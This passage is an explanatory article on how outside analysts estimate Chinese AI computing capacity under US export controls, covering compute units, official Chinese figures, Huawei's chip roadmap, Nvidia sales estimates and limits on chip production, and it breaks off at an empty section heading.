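# How outsiders estimate what foreign AI labs can build when information is sparse and chips are export-controlled

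## What is being estimated, and the chips and rules behind it

Outside analysts try to estimate what a foreign AI lab can build, although they have no access to its chips, training runs or unreleased models. They draw on company accounts, customs records, court filings, pictures of data centres, technical papers and tests of the lab's published models. Their estimate is usually a range, and often a wide one.

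Most of this work concerns China. Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on the industry, puts the United States and China "far ahead of everyone else" in its overview *Geopolitics of AI*. Since October 2022, the US government has also restricted the chips that China may buy, and judging how well those restrictions work requires an estimate of Chinese labs' computing capacity. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, a spring 2026 article in the Chinese technology and policy newsletter ChinaTalk, argued that without a credible number, judgements of the controls "can only be based on hunches".

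### Five meanings of "capability"

The word covers at least five quantities in this literature, and writers slide between them easily.

Take chips to begin with. A country's developers have some stock of AI chips installed, plus whatever they can rent, and an analyst can in principle count both. Even this needs care. Epoch AI's *AI chip sales*, a public database, tracks chips delivered and ready for installation, which may wait a while before they come online. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* treats the compute that a developer uses as distinct from the compute that it owns. (Compute is the field's word for processing capacity, counted in chips or in arithmetic operations.)

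The largest training run one lab could carry out can't be read off the national chip total, because a run needs many chips working on one job for weeks or months. Barath Harithas of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, based his whole argument in *Securing the AGI Laurel* on this difference: "National compute totals are not what matter; concentrated capabilities are." Writing before the end of 2025, he thought that China could already gather about 100,000 chips for one run, then the scale of the leading American runs, and that the state would push to pool hardware so that at least one lab kept up. ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* is more doubtful, because Chinese companies have fewer and weaker chips, would have to concentrate them more than any American lab does, and are competing hard with one another. The two disagree about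 how far rival companies would share chips, which can't be determined from a national total.

The ability of released models is the easiest of the five to check. Anyone with the model's parameters, or a paid account, can give it problems and grade the answers. These tests measure the lab's work at the time it finished the model, which may have been months earlier.

Unreleased models are much harder to estimate than released ones. A lab's best released model gives only a lower bound on what it has in-house. Harithas expected that the United States might learn of major Chinese advances one to two years late, but he based this on China's incentives to hide them, not on any measured delay.

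Outsiders have the least information about plans. Federal Reserve staff (2026) left China out when they charted planned AI clusters through 2030 because they lacked information on its projects. They also marked their figure for existing Chinese clusters as a lower bound.

These quantities constrain one another only loosely. Chips limit the size of a training run, and the size of the run helps predict how good the model will be. But a model can be better than its compute would suggest if the lab uses better methods or distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one). A claim about a lab's next model that is based on a chip count therefore relies on several assumptions, which readers need to know to judge the claim.

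### Training, inference and the unit of account

A language model is a very large set of numbers, its parameters. During training the developer runs text through the model, measures how far its predictions miss, adjusts the parameters slightly and repeats this an enormous number of times. Inference is the running of the finished model to serve users. Both consist almost entirely of multiplications and additions, and analysts count each one as a floating-point operation, or FLOP. A training run has a size, its total FLOP. A chip has a speed, its FLOP per second. (Much of the literature writes "FLOPs" for either, which causes regular confusion.)

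The two connect through a simple product:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed of each × seconds of training × arithmetic utilization

Arithmetic utilization is the share of peak speed that the run achieves. Nvidia rates its H100, the standard AI chip of 2023 and 2024, at about 2 × 10^15 8-bit operations per second. If a lab runs 10,000 of them for 90 days at 40% utilization, all in 8-bit arithmetic, the total is about 6 × 10^25 FLOP. If the lab used only half of those chips and reached 20% utilization, the total would be a quarter of that. An outsider who knew only that the lab owned 10,000 chips could not tell the two cases apart.

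Chips differ in speed, so analysts convert them to a common unit, the H100-equivalent or H100e. Epoch AI divides a chip's peak number of dense 8-bit operations per second by the H100's, then multiplies by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many of these operations per second as an H100, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100e. Epoch AI chose 8-bit operations because it understands that major labs now use them widely, for training as well as inference.

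Overlooking the word "dense" can double an estimate, because chip makers also advertise a figure twice as high for calculations in which half of the numbers are zeros that the chip can skip. CSIS used that higher figure, 4 × 10^15 per H100, to conclude that the major American labs had roughly 30 times the capacity set as a Chinese national target for 2025. With the dense figure, the ratio is about 15, assuming the Chinese target counts the same kind of operations.

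The chip that tests the unit hardest is the H20, which Nvidia designed for the Chinese market. ChinaTalk, drawing on Epoch AI's data, gives Chinese purchases as 1,495,352 H20s, or 223,658 H100e. Dividing the second number by the first gives 0.15, so it takes between six and seven H20s to make one H100e. (The digits are not as exact as they look. Epoch AI often leaves its estimates unrounded because they then add up slightly more accurately.)

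For training, 0.15 is a fair first guess, but it is too low for inference because a model produces text one token (a word or part of one) at a time. For each token, the chip must fetch the model's parameters from memory, along with stored results for everything earlier in the conversation, and it does relatively little arithmetic on each number it fetches. The arithmetic units therefore sit idle much of the time, and speed depends more on memory bandwidth, the rate at which memory delivers data, and on memory capacity, which limits how many conversations the chip can hold at once. Training depends much more on arithmetic speed because it processes long stretches of text in parallel and reuses each fetched parameter many times. *Heterogeneous Computing* (2026) adds that for AI agents, programs that work through long tasks in many steps, memory capacity can be the bottleneck even while the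 arithmetic units and the memory connection are both partly idle.

Nvidia reduced the H20's arithmetic performance but gave it unusually high memory bandwidth. ChinaTalk judges it "arguably more powerful than the H100 for serving inference", though it counts as less than a sixth of an H100 in the common unit.

Epoch AI has since built a second measure, which compares chips by memory and chip-to-chip communication as well as arithmetic (Li, 2026, *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*). Growth estimates depend heavily on which measure is used. Li (2026), in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, found that capacity grew 4.6 times for agent work, against 2.6 times for plain 8-bit compute. The assumed workload is described in *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), on the Russian technology site iXBT. Each request has 262,000 tokens of context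 already in memory and adds about 1,000 new ones. On that workload, Nvidia's recent GB300 has eight times the capacity of an H200, a far bigger lead than it has in peak arithmetic. The new measure describes potential capacity and leaves out software. When Epoch AI checked it against a real model, Kimi K3, the GB300 delivered about half of the calculated throughput.

H100e understates the inference performance of Chinese labs' H20s, but it also understates that of the newest American chips, which those labs cannot legally import. Adjusting only the Chinese labs' figures therefore makes the gap look smaller than it is.

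A chip may also fall short of its rated speed. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* reports Huawei overtaking Nvidia as China's leading source of AI computing power, but warns that rated speed "may not reflect real-world performance". ChinaTalk also treats the real quality of Huawei's chips and software as an open question.

### The controls, by date

Export controls are rules that require a licence to send specified goods or technology to certain countries or companies. In the US, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces them. Estimators use the history of these rules to work out which chips could legally reach China in which months.

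The first broad rule came on 7 October 2022. It covered advanced computing chips and computers that contain them, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023). The test for a chip combined its arithmetic speed with the speed of its links to other chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which kept roughly the arithmetic speed of the A100 and H100 but had slower links to satisfy the rule. An H800 still counts as 1.0 H100e because the unit ignores link speed, even though large training runs depend on it.

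On 17 October 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) closed this route, ending sales of the A800 and H800. Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023) explains that BIS replaced the link speed test with one based on performance density, roughly a chip's arithmetic speed divided by its area, and widened licensing requirements to 43 countries to catch shipments through third parties. BIS said it aimed to restrict China's ability both to buy advanced chips and to make those "critical for military advantage". Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's next China model, the H20, was on sale from February 2024 to April 2025.

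In April 2025 the Commerce Department required a licence for the H20 as well, which stopped its sale. The US government lifted the restriction in July, but Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) notes that China then restricted H20 imports itself. After that, analysts could no longer infer Chinese purchases from US export rules alone.

In December 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved customers in China. *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China*, a report from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, rates the H200 as almost six times as powerful as the H20. It also calculates that the chip's total processing performance (operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation) is almost ten times the export-control threshold. ChinaTalk still left the H200 out of its spring 2026 count because the orders were unconfirmed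 and seemed to be in "regulatory limbo".

Until November 2026, the rules dealt mainly with where chips went, and Chinese companies could rent the same chips in data centres abroad, according to the law firm A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026). Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports that a rule in force since 19 November extends licensing to data centres anywhere that provide large amounts of computing to companies headquartered in China.

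Nvidia made the A800, H800 and H20 for China, so outsiders can use each model's total sales as a close estimate of its sales there. Nvidia sold the A100 worldwide, and ChinaTalk is much less confident in its estimate of how many of those went to China.

### Who is looking, and what they can see

Research institutes such as Epoch AI work from company accounts, customs records, press reports and published chip specifications, and cannot require anyone to answer questions. They usually show their method so that others can find mistakes.

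Analysts who serve investors follow the supply chain more closely because their clients trade on that information. Policy researchers then use the analysts' shipment figures. CSIS took its chip totals from SemiAnalysis, one such analyst firm, and Epoch AI's sales estimates also draw on analysts' numbers. Two published estimates that agree may therefore rely on the same source, which would make their agreement weaker evidence than it seems.

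Reporters have interviewed sellers of banned chips inside China, looked at sales contracts and seen photographs of the goods. They learn a lot about particular deals but very little about the whole market. Prosecutors can obtain internal records, so a US indictment can include dollar values and dates that no outside researcher could get. But indictments cover only the cases prosecutors choose to bring, and their contents are allegations until a court has ruled.

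Government testers instead examine the models themselves. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government body that tests AI models, can run a Chinese model and measure what it does. Such a test gives strong evidence about a released model's ability but hardly any about the hardware behind it.

Intelligence agencies may see more than all of these, but what they know about Chinese compute, and how reliably, is not public. ChinaTalk could only "hope that the U.S. secretly maintains a credible estimate". Outside readers cannot safely assume that a better classified estimate exists, or that official statements rest on one.

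Several of the most capable Chinese labs publish their models' parameters and papers that describe the training in some detail, so outsiders can often study a Chinese model more closely than a closed American one. The same labs say much less about how many chips they hold, where they rent more and what they are training now. Commercial rivalry explains part of this, as it does at American labs. Harithas adds a strategic motive, since the weaker side in a contest gains by hiding both its strengths and its weaknesses.

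Export controls also give a lab that used restricted chips good reason not to name them. *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* (Singh, 2026) reports that Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, claimed on X that DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group had developed their latest models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which US rules bar from export to China. A post on X is weak evidence for such a specific claim. Even if the claim is right, it doesn't establish whether the chips were in China or in a rented data centre abroad. Before November 2026, their location often determined whether a lab had broken the rules or lawfully bought computing time.

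## Announced plans and testimony

Public statements like DePue's post are the most plentiful kind of evidence about Chinese computing capacity. Ministries announce national totals, companies publish roadmaps and budgets, and executives answer questions from reporters and senators. Some of these speakers know far more than an outside researcher ever will, but most also benefit from being believed.

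### From announcement to working chips

An announced data centre adds nothing to a lab's capacity until someone has financed it, built it, connected enough electricity, installed chips and put them to use. A project can stall at any of these steps, and news reports often don't distinguish between them. In August 2026 the Chinese company Envision announced that its AI campus in Inner Mongolia had started operating. Global Times' *China’s intelligent computing power projected to soar 87.9% in 2026* gives the site a "planned total capacity" of 2 gigawatts. The capacity running on opening day could have been much smaller.

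DeepSeek is building a data centre in the same region and plans to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950DT chips there, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei speeds up launch of new AI chip to take on Nvidia*. Getting the chips may be harder than finishing the building, because the site would need at least half of the roughly 320,000 950DTs for which Huawei can get enough memory in 2026, by Epoch AI's median estimate.

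Permission to buy chips doesn't guarantee delivery. Exame's *China quer quadruplicar capacidade de computação para IA até 2030* (2026) reports that the Chinese government authorised DeepSeek to buy Nvidia's H200 early in 2026, weeks after Washington had allowed limited sales. Later that year, The Korea Times' *How China gets the Nvidia chips it needs to develop AI* described US conditions that made shipments hard to approve, and a reported reluctance in Beijing to buy.

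Other projects were built but not used. In 2022 China launched the "East Data, West Computing" scheme to move computing work to western regions, where land is cheap and power is plentiful. ServerNews' *Китай рассчитывает вчетверо увеличить вычислительные мощности для ИИ к 2030 году*, citing the South China Morning Post, reports that data centres in the scheme stand idle and that selling their capacity takes effort. An analyst who counted buildings, or even chips, to estimate capacity would still include them.

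### The official compute total

China's National Data Administration puts the country's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025 at 1,590,000 petaFLOP per second, which is 1.59 × 10^21 FLOP per second. An H100 performs about 0.99 × 10^15 dense 16-bit operations per second and twice as many 8-bit ones. The total therefore equals one of two numbers:

- 1.59 × 10^21 ÷ (0.99 × 10^15) ≈ 1.6 million H100s, if the administration counted 16-bit operations
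- 1.59 × 10^21 ÷ (1.98 × 10^15) ≈ 0.8 million H100s, if it counted 8-bit operations

The figure has circulated without a stated numerical precision. A reader posted it that way under ChinaTalk's compute count and cited a government speech, apparently the one that Liu Liehong, the head of the administration, gave at the China Development Forum on 23 March 2026. (Trivium China's *Liu Liehong talks up China’s AI surge* (2026) remarked on his "eye-catching numbers" that day.) The administration's full report followed on 8 June and gives the figure in 16-bit operations, according to Xinhua's 高 (2026), in *报告指出:我国智能算力规模位居全球第二*, so the larger conversion is the right one. That conversion also comes to about 1.6 million H100e, because most recent AI chips, like the H100, run twice as fast in 8-bit arithmetic as in 16-bit.

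The 16-bit label leaves it unclear whether operators reported the doubled speed that Nvidia advertises for calculations with many zeros. If they did, the Nvidia part of the total is twice what it should be.

The age of the chips matters more. Neither 高 nor CCPIT's *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026), an English account of the same report, breaks the total down by type of chip. By ChinaTalk's conversion, an A100, a chip from 2020, counts as about 0.32 of an H100. The same total could be 1.6 million H100s or about five million A100s. The A100s would be far worse for large training runs, because three times as many chips would have to exchange results with one another.

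The machines are also scattered. The administration counted 42 clusters on the scale of 10,000 chips or more, and its national platform could schedule work on 110,000 petaFLOP per second, about 7% of the total. This suggests that the state could direct only a small part of the national total to one project at short notice. It doesn't show how much of the total was in use, since companies may keep their own chips busy without the platform. CGTN (2026) reported that a national platform had connected 72% of a larger total by the end of March 2026, though a connection may only let officials monitor a site.

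ChinaTalk's own count was 2.8 million H100e, including about 1 million that Chinese companies could rent abroad. The remaining 1.8 million is close to the official 1.6 million, which gives the official figure some support. However, the two counts have different dates, and owners of smuggled chips have good reason not to report them to a government.

Official figures for China's AI computing capacity at the end of June 2026 differ by about 10%. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology gave 2,185 exaFLOP per second (one exaFLOP is 1,000 petaFLOP), as *China's intelligent computing capacity reaches 2,185 EFLOPS* (Lin and Zhang, 2026) reports. The director of the National Institute of Data Development gave 2,400, according to Internet Info Agency (2026). Mistaking Liu's later total of more than 3,100 for AI compute would be a bigger error. Interfax's *Китай намерен вчетверо увеличить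 общую производительность ИИ-систем к 2030 году* presents that total as the figure for all computing in the country. The ministry's figure for AI compute alone was 2,592 at the end of September, as WAM's *China’s digital industry revenue rises 14.8%* (2026) reports.

Outsiders can also compare growth in the official series with estimates of chip production. Between June and September the ministry's total rose by 407 exaFLOP per second, equivalent to about 410,000 H100s if the ministry also counts in 16-bit. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce the equivalent of 880,000 H100s in 2026, an average of 220,000 a quarter. If Huawei produced that average, nearly half of the increase would have to come from other Chinese chipmakers, imports, or older chips that operators had only just switched on, unless the ministry changed what it counts.

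### Huawei's roadmap and other promises

In *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect* (September 2025), the Huawei executive Eric Xu gave launch dates and speeds for the company's next AI chips. A year later, its rotating chairman, Wang Tao, moved some of the launches to earlier dates.

| Chip | Launch date given in 2025 | 8-bit speed (petaFLOP per second) | Later news |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Q1 2026 | 1 | In mass production in Q1 2026 (Epoch AI) |
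| Ascend 950DT | Q4 2026 | 1 | Mass production likely in the second half of 2026 (Epoch AI) |
| Ascend 960 | Q4 2027 | 2 | Huawei now promises the 960DT for Q1 2027 and the 960PR for Q3 2027 (The Straits Times) |
| Ascend 970 | Q4 2028 | 4 | Still due in 2028 (The Straits Times) |

Huawei met its date for the 950PR, but perhaps with a weaker product than it had described. Xu said the chip would have Huawei's own low-cost version of high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that sits right beside the processor in leading AI chips. Epoch AI thinks Huawei probably used a slower, more plentiful kind of memory instead. In a purported photograph of the chip, the memory sits too far from the processor for high-bandwidth memory, and the 950PR has half the memory bandwidth of the older 910C.

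The September 2026 claim that the next chip will arrive three quarters early applies only to the 960DT. It gives only a launch date, so outsiders can't use it to work out how many chips Huawei will make. The Straits Times notes that Wang did not address the manufacturing bottlenecks, and Huawei had recently raised the price of the 950DT by 60%, telling customers that components were scarce.

Huawei's plans for linking chips into large systems are harder to follow. Xu promised a machine with up to 15,488 of the 960s. dpa-AFX's *Huawei Moves Up Ascend 960DT AI Chip Launch To Q1 2027* (2026) describes a newly announced design with 4,096 chips, which the analyst Rui Ma thought looked smaller than the earlier one. Yet *Чип Huawei Ascend 960 создали с опережением графика, он вдвое быстрее предшественника* (2026), on the Russian site iXBT, reports that Huawei presented the 15,488-chip machine at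 the same event. Huawei may intend to sell both. The machine for the 950 generation should hold up to 8,192 chips by the end of 2026. *WAIC 2026“超节点”密集登场 国产AI基础设施迈向系统级竞争时代* (杨, 2026) reports that Huawei exhibited one with 1,024 in July.

Some national plans have also met their goals. China's 2017 AI strategy called for major breakthroughs by 2025, with some technologies at a world-leading level. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* judges that DeepSeek's research met that goal. Another plan, translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, aimed for more than 300 exaFLOP per second of computing by 2025, with 35% of it for AI. That put the AI target at 105 exaFLOP per second, and the reported outcome was 1,590. A change of unit may explain part of the overshoot. If the planners counted 32-bit operations, which AI chips perform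 much more slowly than 16-bit ones, the two numbers are not comparable.

The industry ministry has set a 2030 target of 9,800 exaFLOP per second, about what 10 million H100s can deliver in 16-bit arithmetic. ServerNews reports that the plan comes with 3.7 trillion yuan of spending on information infrastructure, while Exame reports 3.8 trillion. Both figures exceed $500 billion.

Alibaba has set aside 380 billion yuan, about $54 billion, for computing and AI infrastructure, Exame reports. If a third of this went on Ascend 950DTs at $20,000 each, the price Epoch AI assumes, Alibaba could buy 900,000, nearly three times as many as Epoch AI thinks Huawei can make in 2026. The budget is good evidence that Alibaba wants chips and can pay for them, but Huawei's production limits how many 950DTs it can get. Alibaba is a listed company, so its accounts will eventually show what it spent. ByteDance,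 the company behind TikTok, is privately held, so outsiders depend largely on press reports for its spending plans.

### Weighing a speaker's interest

In May 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said he saw no evidence of chip diversion, the redirection of controlled chips to a prohibited buyer. The Straits Times' *How the Nvidia scandal exposes Chinese access to US chips* recounts that Huang lobbied President Trump to allow high-end chip sales to China. Proof of widespread diversion would have helped his opponents, so he had an interest in denying it. He also may not have known where the chips ended up, because Nvidia sells to computer makers, who sell to others. His denial is very weak evidence, since he would probably have said the same thing whether or not diversion was common.

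On 3 December 2026, Huang told the Senate Banking Committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." IBTimes UK's *'You Want Us To Believe You're This Naive?'*, which carries the quotation, adds that he dated his first suspicions to "around 2025", possibly before the denial. The admission is much better evidence than the denial because it hurts Nvidia's case for looser rules. It still deserves some discount because federal investigations were under way and a flat denial would have been hard to sustain. Huang gave no quantity, so his testimony can't narrow estimates of how many chips smugglers moved.

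Other parts of his testimony were in his own interest. The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026) reports that he insisted Nvidia never knowingly diverted chips, and said it had found no proof of smuggling by Megaspeed, a Singapore-based customer under investigation. Nvidia's conduct is more informative than these statements. It stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025, a month after Huang's denial, because it had been unable to carry out some shipment inspections.

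Senators at the hearing spoke of Chinese developers using chips remotely in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) shows that the committee's chairman attributed this to "reports", so his statement doesn't independently confirm it.

Chinese executives also admit weaknesses. Dong Longfei, a senior vice president of the chipmaker Moore Threads, told 杨 that demand for computing exceeds supply, but he sells chips, and scarcity is good for sales. Huawei's 60% price rise is stronger evidence because customers have to pay it. Xu's speech contains a more damaging admission, that mainland China will lag in chip manufacturing technology "for a relatively long time". He also boasted that Huawei's 8,192-chip machine would have 56.8 times as many processors as a coming Nvidia system and 6.7 times its computing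 power. Dividing 6.7 by 56.8 gives each Huawei chip about an eighth of the power of an Nvidia processor, as Xu counted them.

Anonymous sources are harder to weigh because readers can't see what the speaker stands to gain. CSIS relies on them at several points. Former officials told CSIS that the Biden administration understood by December 2022 that its first chip controls would not work as intended, ten months before it changed them. These officials were in a position to know, but they also had reason to show that they had spotted the mistake early. CSIS also repeats SemiAnalysis's claim, based on unnamed industry sources, that DeepSeek had 50,000 Nvidia chips of the H100's generation (10,000 H100s, 10,000 H800s and 30,000 H20s). That is only about 24,500 H100e, so an estimate of DeepSeek's computing power depends on the mix of chips as well as the total, and outsiders can't check either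 figure.

Evidence that doesn't depend on the speaker's honesty is a better guide than the speaker's word alone. DeepSeek had a motive to hide any use of banned H100s, so its statement that it trained on H800s proves little by itself. CSIS cites the analyst Ben Thompson's observation that many of DeepSeek's technical methods suit chips with slow links, such as the H800. This supports DeepSeek's claim but doesn't rule out that the company had other chips too.

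### Ambitions and achievements

Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, thinks Chinese plans get far too much credit in American debate. She argues that people mistake ambitions for achievements, often by reading central policy documents as descriptions of what China can already do. She says they also mistake resources, such as electricity, for usable capability. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but industry uses almost two-thirds of it, and plentiful power can't replace missing chips. Qian attributes these mistakes to anxiety about losing a race, which leads people to seize on whatever evidence confirms the fear.

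CSIS takes announced plans more seriously. In February 2025 Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, told Xi Jinping that he was leading more than 2,000 companies towards 70% self-sufficiency in semiconductors by 2028. Ren had good reason to sound confident, because Xi's government supports the effort. CSIS still thinks such predictions "should be taken seriously", because the Chinese state keeps funding favoured industries even when the wider economy is weak. The 950PR launched on time, which supports this view.

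Qian objects to counting a plan as present capacity, while CSIS is arguing about what China may have in a few years, so both can be right. An estimator can also avoid the dispute by assuming the plan succeeds and checking whether the answer changes. Epoch AI did this with Huawei and found that even if Huawei delivers its roadmap and Chinese memory makers meet their expansion targets, Huawei will not catch up with Nvidia before 2030.

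## Counting legal imports and Chinese-made chips

Company accounts are firmer evidence than roadmaps because Nvidia and AMD must report their revenue to shareholders. The companies don't regularly disclose how many chips they sold, let alone how many went to China, so analysts estimate those numbers by dividing revenue by the price per chip.

### From revenue to chips

The calculation for each model is:

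chips sold = revenue from that model ÷ average price

Analysts then convert the count to H100e.

Every quarter, Nvidia reports its "compute" revenue, which comes almost entirely from AI chips and the servers built around them. Epoch AI uses executives' statements on earnings calls to divide this revenue among chip models, then takes prices from press reports and analysts.

Dividing Nvidia's H20 revenue by the chip's price gives an estimate of how many it sold. Nvidia's compute revenue from February 2024 to January 2025 was $102.3 billion, and about 13% of it, or $13.3 billion, came from the H20. At Epoch AI's middle price of $12,200, that is 1.09 million chips. Nvidia sold another $4.6 billion worth in spring 2025, which at $11,400 each adds about 400,000. The total, 1.49 million, almost exactly matches ChinaTalk's count.

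Most of the uncertainty comes from the price per chip, which Epoch AI puts at $10,000 to $15,000 in 2024 and $10,000 to $13,000 in 2025. For the same revenue, the lowest prices give 1.79 million chips and the highest give 1.24 million.

Nvidia has disclosed enough to test the method on its sales outside China. By October 2025 it had sold 4 million chips of the H100's generation and 3 million of the next one, Blackwell. Epoch AI's model gave 4.3 million and 2.54 million, about 8% too high and 15% too low. The test does not directly check the estimates for the chips Nvidia sells in China, whose prices and share of revenue Epoch AI had to estimate separately.

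Revenue by region is a looser check. CSIS notes that Nvidia's disclosed sales to China exceeded $9 billion in the year when the A800 and H800 were legal. ChinaTalk's counts of those two chips, at Epoch AI's prices, come to about $5 billion. The counts could still be right, because the sales total includes chips that few people use for AI, and Nvidia classifies these sales by billing location. Such a comparison could reveal a count that was several times too high, but is unlikely to reveal one that was off by a third.

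### The legal total

ChinaTalk added up six models in its spring 2026 count:

| Chip | Number bought | H100e | H100e per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 197,789 | 62,363 | 0.32 |
| Nvidia A800 | 121,077 | 38,175 | 0.32 |
| Nvidia H800 | 116,423 | 116,423 | 1.00 |
| Nvidia H20 | 1,495,352 | 223,658 | 0.15 |
| AMD MI250X | about 3,000 | 582 | 0.19 |
| AMD MI308X | 32,500 | 21,523 | 0.66 |
| Total | about 1.97 million | about 463,000 | |

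The estimate's 90% interval runs from 395,000 to 570,000 H100e, and most of that width comes from uncertainty in ChinaTalk's guess at China's share of A100 sales. According to CSIS, DeepSeek's parent company had more than 10,000 A100s by mid-2022, and only four other Chinese companies had that many chips. Together the five would have had at least 50,000 advanced chips, which is consistent with the estimate of 198,000 A100s nationwide but doesn't confirm it.

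The MI308X row looks wrong. AMD designed the chip to comply with the export limits, as Nvidia did with the H20, yet in ChinaTalk's figures it is more than four times as fast as the H20. The Institute for Progress calculates that the H100 exceeds the threshold for total processing performance almost tenfold. A chip with 0.66 of the H100's speed would exceed it more than sixfold, and AMD could not have sold it to China without a licence. If the true ratio is nearer the H20's 0.15, the 32,500 chips are worth about 4,900 H100e, and the legal total falls by less than 4% to 446,000, well inside the interval.

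The number of AMD chips is also disputed. In its methodology, Epoch AI doubts that AMD ever shipped the MI308X in volume. But according to figures from the market research firm IDC, apparently for 2025, AMD shipped 160,000 cards in China and Nvidia shipped 2.2 million (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia market share in China falls to less than 60 percent*).

IDC's figure of 2.2 million Nvidia cards can't consist mainly of H20s. At Epoch AI's 2025 price, that many H20s would have cost about $25 billion, over five times Nvidia's H20 revenue in spring 2025 before the licence requirement stopped sales. IDC probably also counts weaker cards, whereas Epoch AI excludes gaming chips and sets sales of the L40, a lower-grade data-centre chip, to zero. IDC's totals can't be converted to H100e without a list of the models it counted.

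### Approved chips that did not arrive

ChinaTalk left out the H200, and later events support that choice. In January 2026, BIS began reviewing applications to export the H200, AMD's MI325X and similar chips to China case by case, according to its *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026). Companies asked to ship 3.4 million chips to China between December 2025 and May 2026, and BIS approved 879,868, according to data published by the House Foreign Affairs Committee and reported in Hindustan Times' *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China*. At one H100e each, the approved chips would total almost twice the amount in the table above.

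Very few of the approved chips seem to have arrived. Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, estimates that only about 40,000 H200s had entered mainland China by November 2026. That is less than 5% of the approved number, though the approvals also cover AMD's chips, which his estimate excludes. The committee's data include approvals of 75,000 H200s each for Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent, all marked "not shipped".

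A delivery needs stock, a willing buyer and Beijing's consent as well as a licence. Forkast, citing Reuters, reports orders for more than 2 million H200s, against a stock of about 700,000. Reuters' *Lawmakers Press US on Nvidia H200 China Licenses* (2025) reports that Nvidia told clients it would ship 40,000 to 80,000 from stock, beginning before mid-February. But US officials did not confirm that any H200s had begun shipping until a hearing on 14 July, according to Legis1. If Grunewald is right, about eleven months of permitted sales delivered no more than the low end of that planned first batch. Nvidia has since said that the licences came with "strict conditions and limited volumes" and that it has stopped shipping H200s to China, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump administration approved nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD AI chip shipments*.

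BIS has warned against treating licences as exports. In 2021 another committee release showed that suppliers of Huawei and SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, had received approvals worth almost $103 billion. BIS replied that approvals alone were not enough "to derive meaningful insight into the exports", according to Bloomberg's *Huawei and SMIC Scored Billions in U.S. Licenses, Lawmakers Say*. Two years later it added that licences usually last four years and that many are not fully used, according to Zonebourse's *Les États-Unis ont approuvé 192 licences d'exportation pour des entreprises chinoises*. If the H200 licences last as long, shipments could resume. An estimator should therefore exclude the undelivered chips from current stock but count them as possible future supply.

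Lawfare uses "nearly 900,000" for a different quantity, the most H200-equivalents that China could receive under the January rule, which limits shipments of each chip to half of its US sales. The similarity to the number of approvals appears to be a coincidence.

### From wafer to finished chip

Huawei publishes no chip revenue that an analyst could divide by a price, so estimates of its output start from materials.

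A factory prints many copies of a circuit on a silicon wafer and cuts the wafer into separate pieces, called dies. Some don't work, and the share that do is the yield. Packaging then joins the good dies to stacks of high-bandwidth memory. Huawei's main chip of 2025, the Ascend 910C, needs two dies. It also needs about eight memory stacks, judging by the calculation of Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, that 13 million stacks are enough for 1.6 million chips. For the 910C, then:

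finished chips = the smaller of (good dies ÷ 2) and (memory stacks ÷ 8), less packaging losses

The estimate of Chinese-made chips starts with wafers. Patel and colleagues, who work at SemiAnalysis, put SMIC's advanced capacity at 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025. Suppose that a wafer holds 80 dies, a figure chosen only for illustration, and that 30% of them work. The 30% is Mizuho Securities' estimate of the 910C's yield, reported in TechNode's *Huawei to ship 700000 Ascend AI chips in 2025 despite yield challenges* (2025). A tenth of SMIC's capacity would then give about 1.3 million good dies a year, enough for 650,000 chips at two dies each. Raising the yield to 40% would add more than 200,000 chips from the same number of wafers.

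Huawei also had a large stock of dies that TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips, produced in violation of US export controls. Government officials told CSIS that there were more than 2 million, while Patel and colleagues count over 2.9 million. CSIS's industry sources said that about 75% of 910Cs survive packaging, according to Wccftech's *China’s Huawei Can Make ~750,000 Advanced AI Chips Despite US Sanctions*. Since each 910C uses two dies, the lower count is enough for 750,000 finished chips and the higher one for almost 1.1 million, not including any made with dies from SMIC.

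Memory was the tightest limit on Huawei's chip output in 2025. Patel and colleagues thought SMIC could make enough dies that year for a million 910Cs and almost half a million of the older, single-die 910Bs, but they expected Huawei to finish only 805,000 chips because it lacked the memory for more. Most of the 13 million memory stacks had come from Samsung, which shipped 7 million in the month between the announcement of US memory controls in December 2024 and the date exporters had to comply. They forecast that China's own memory maker, CXMT, would produce about 2 million stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs.

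### Chinese-made chips in total

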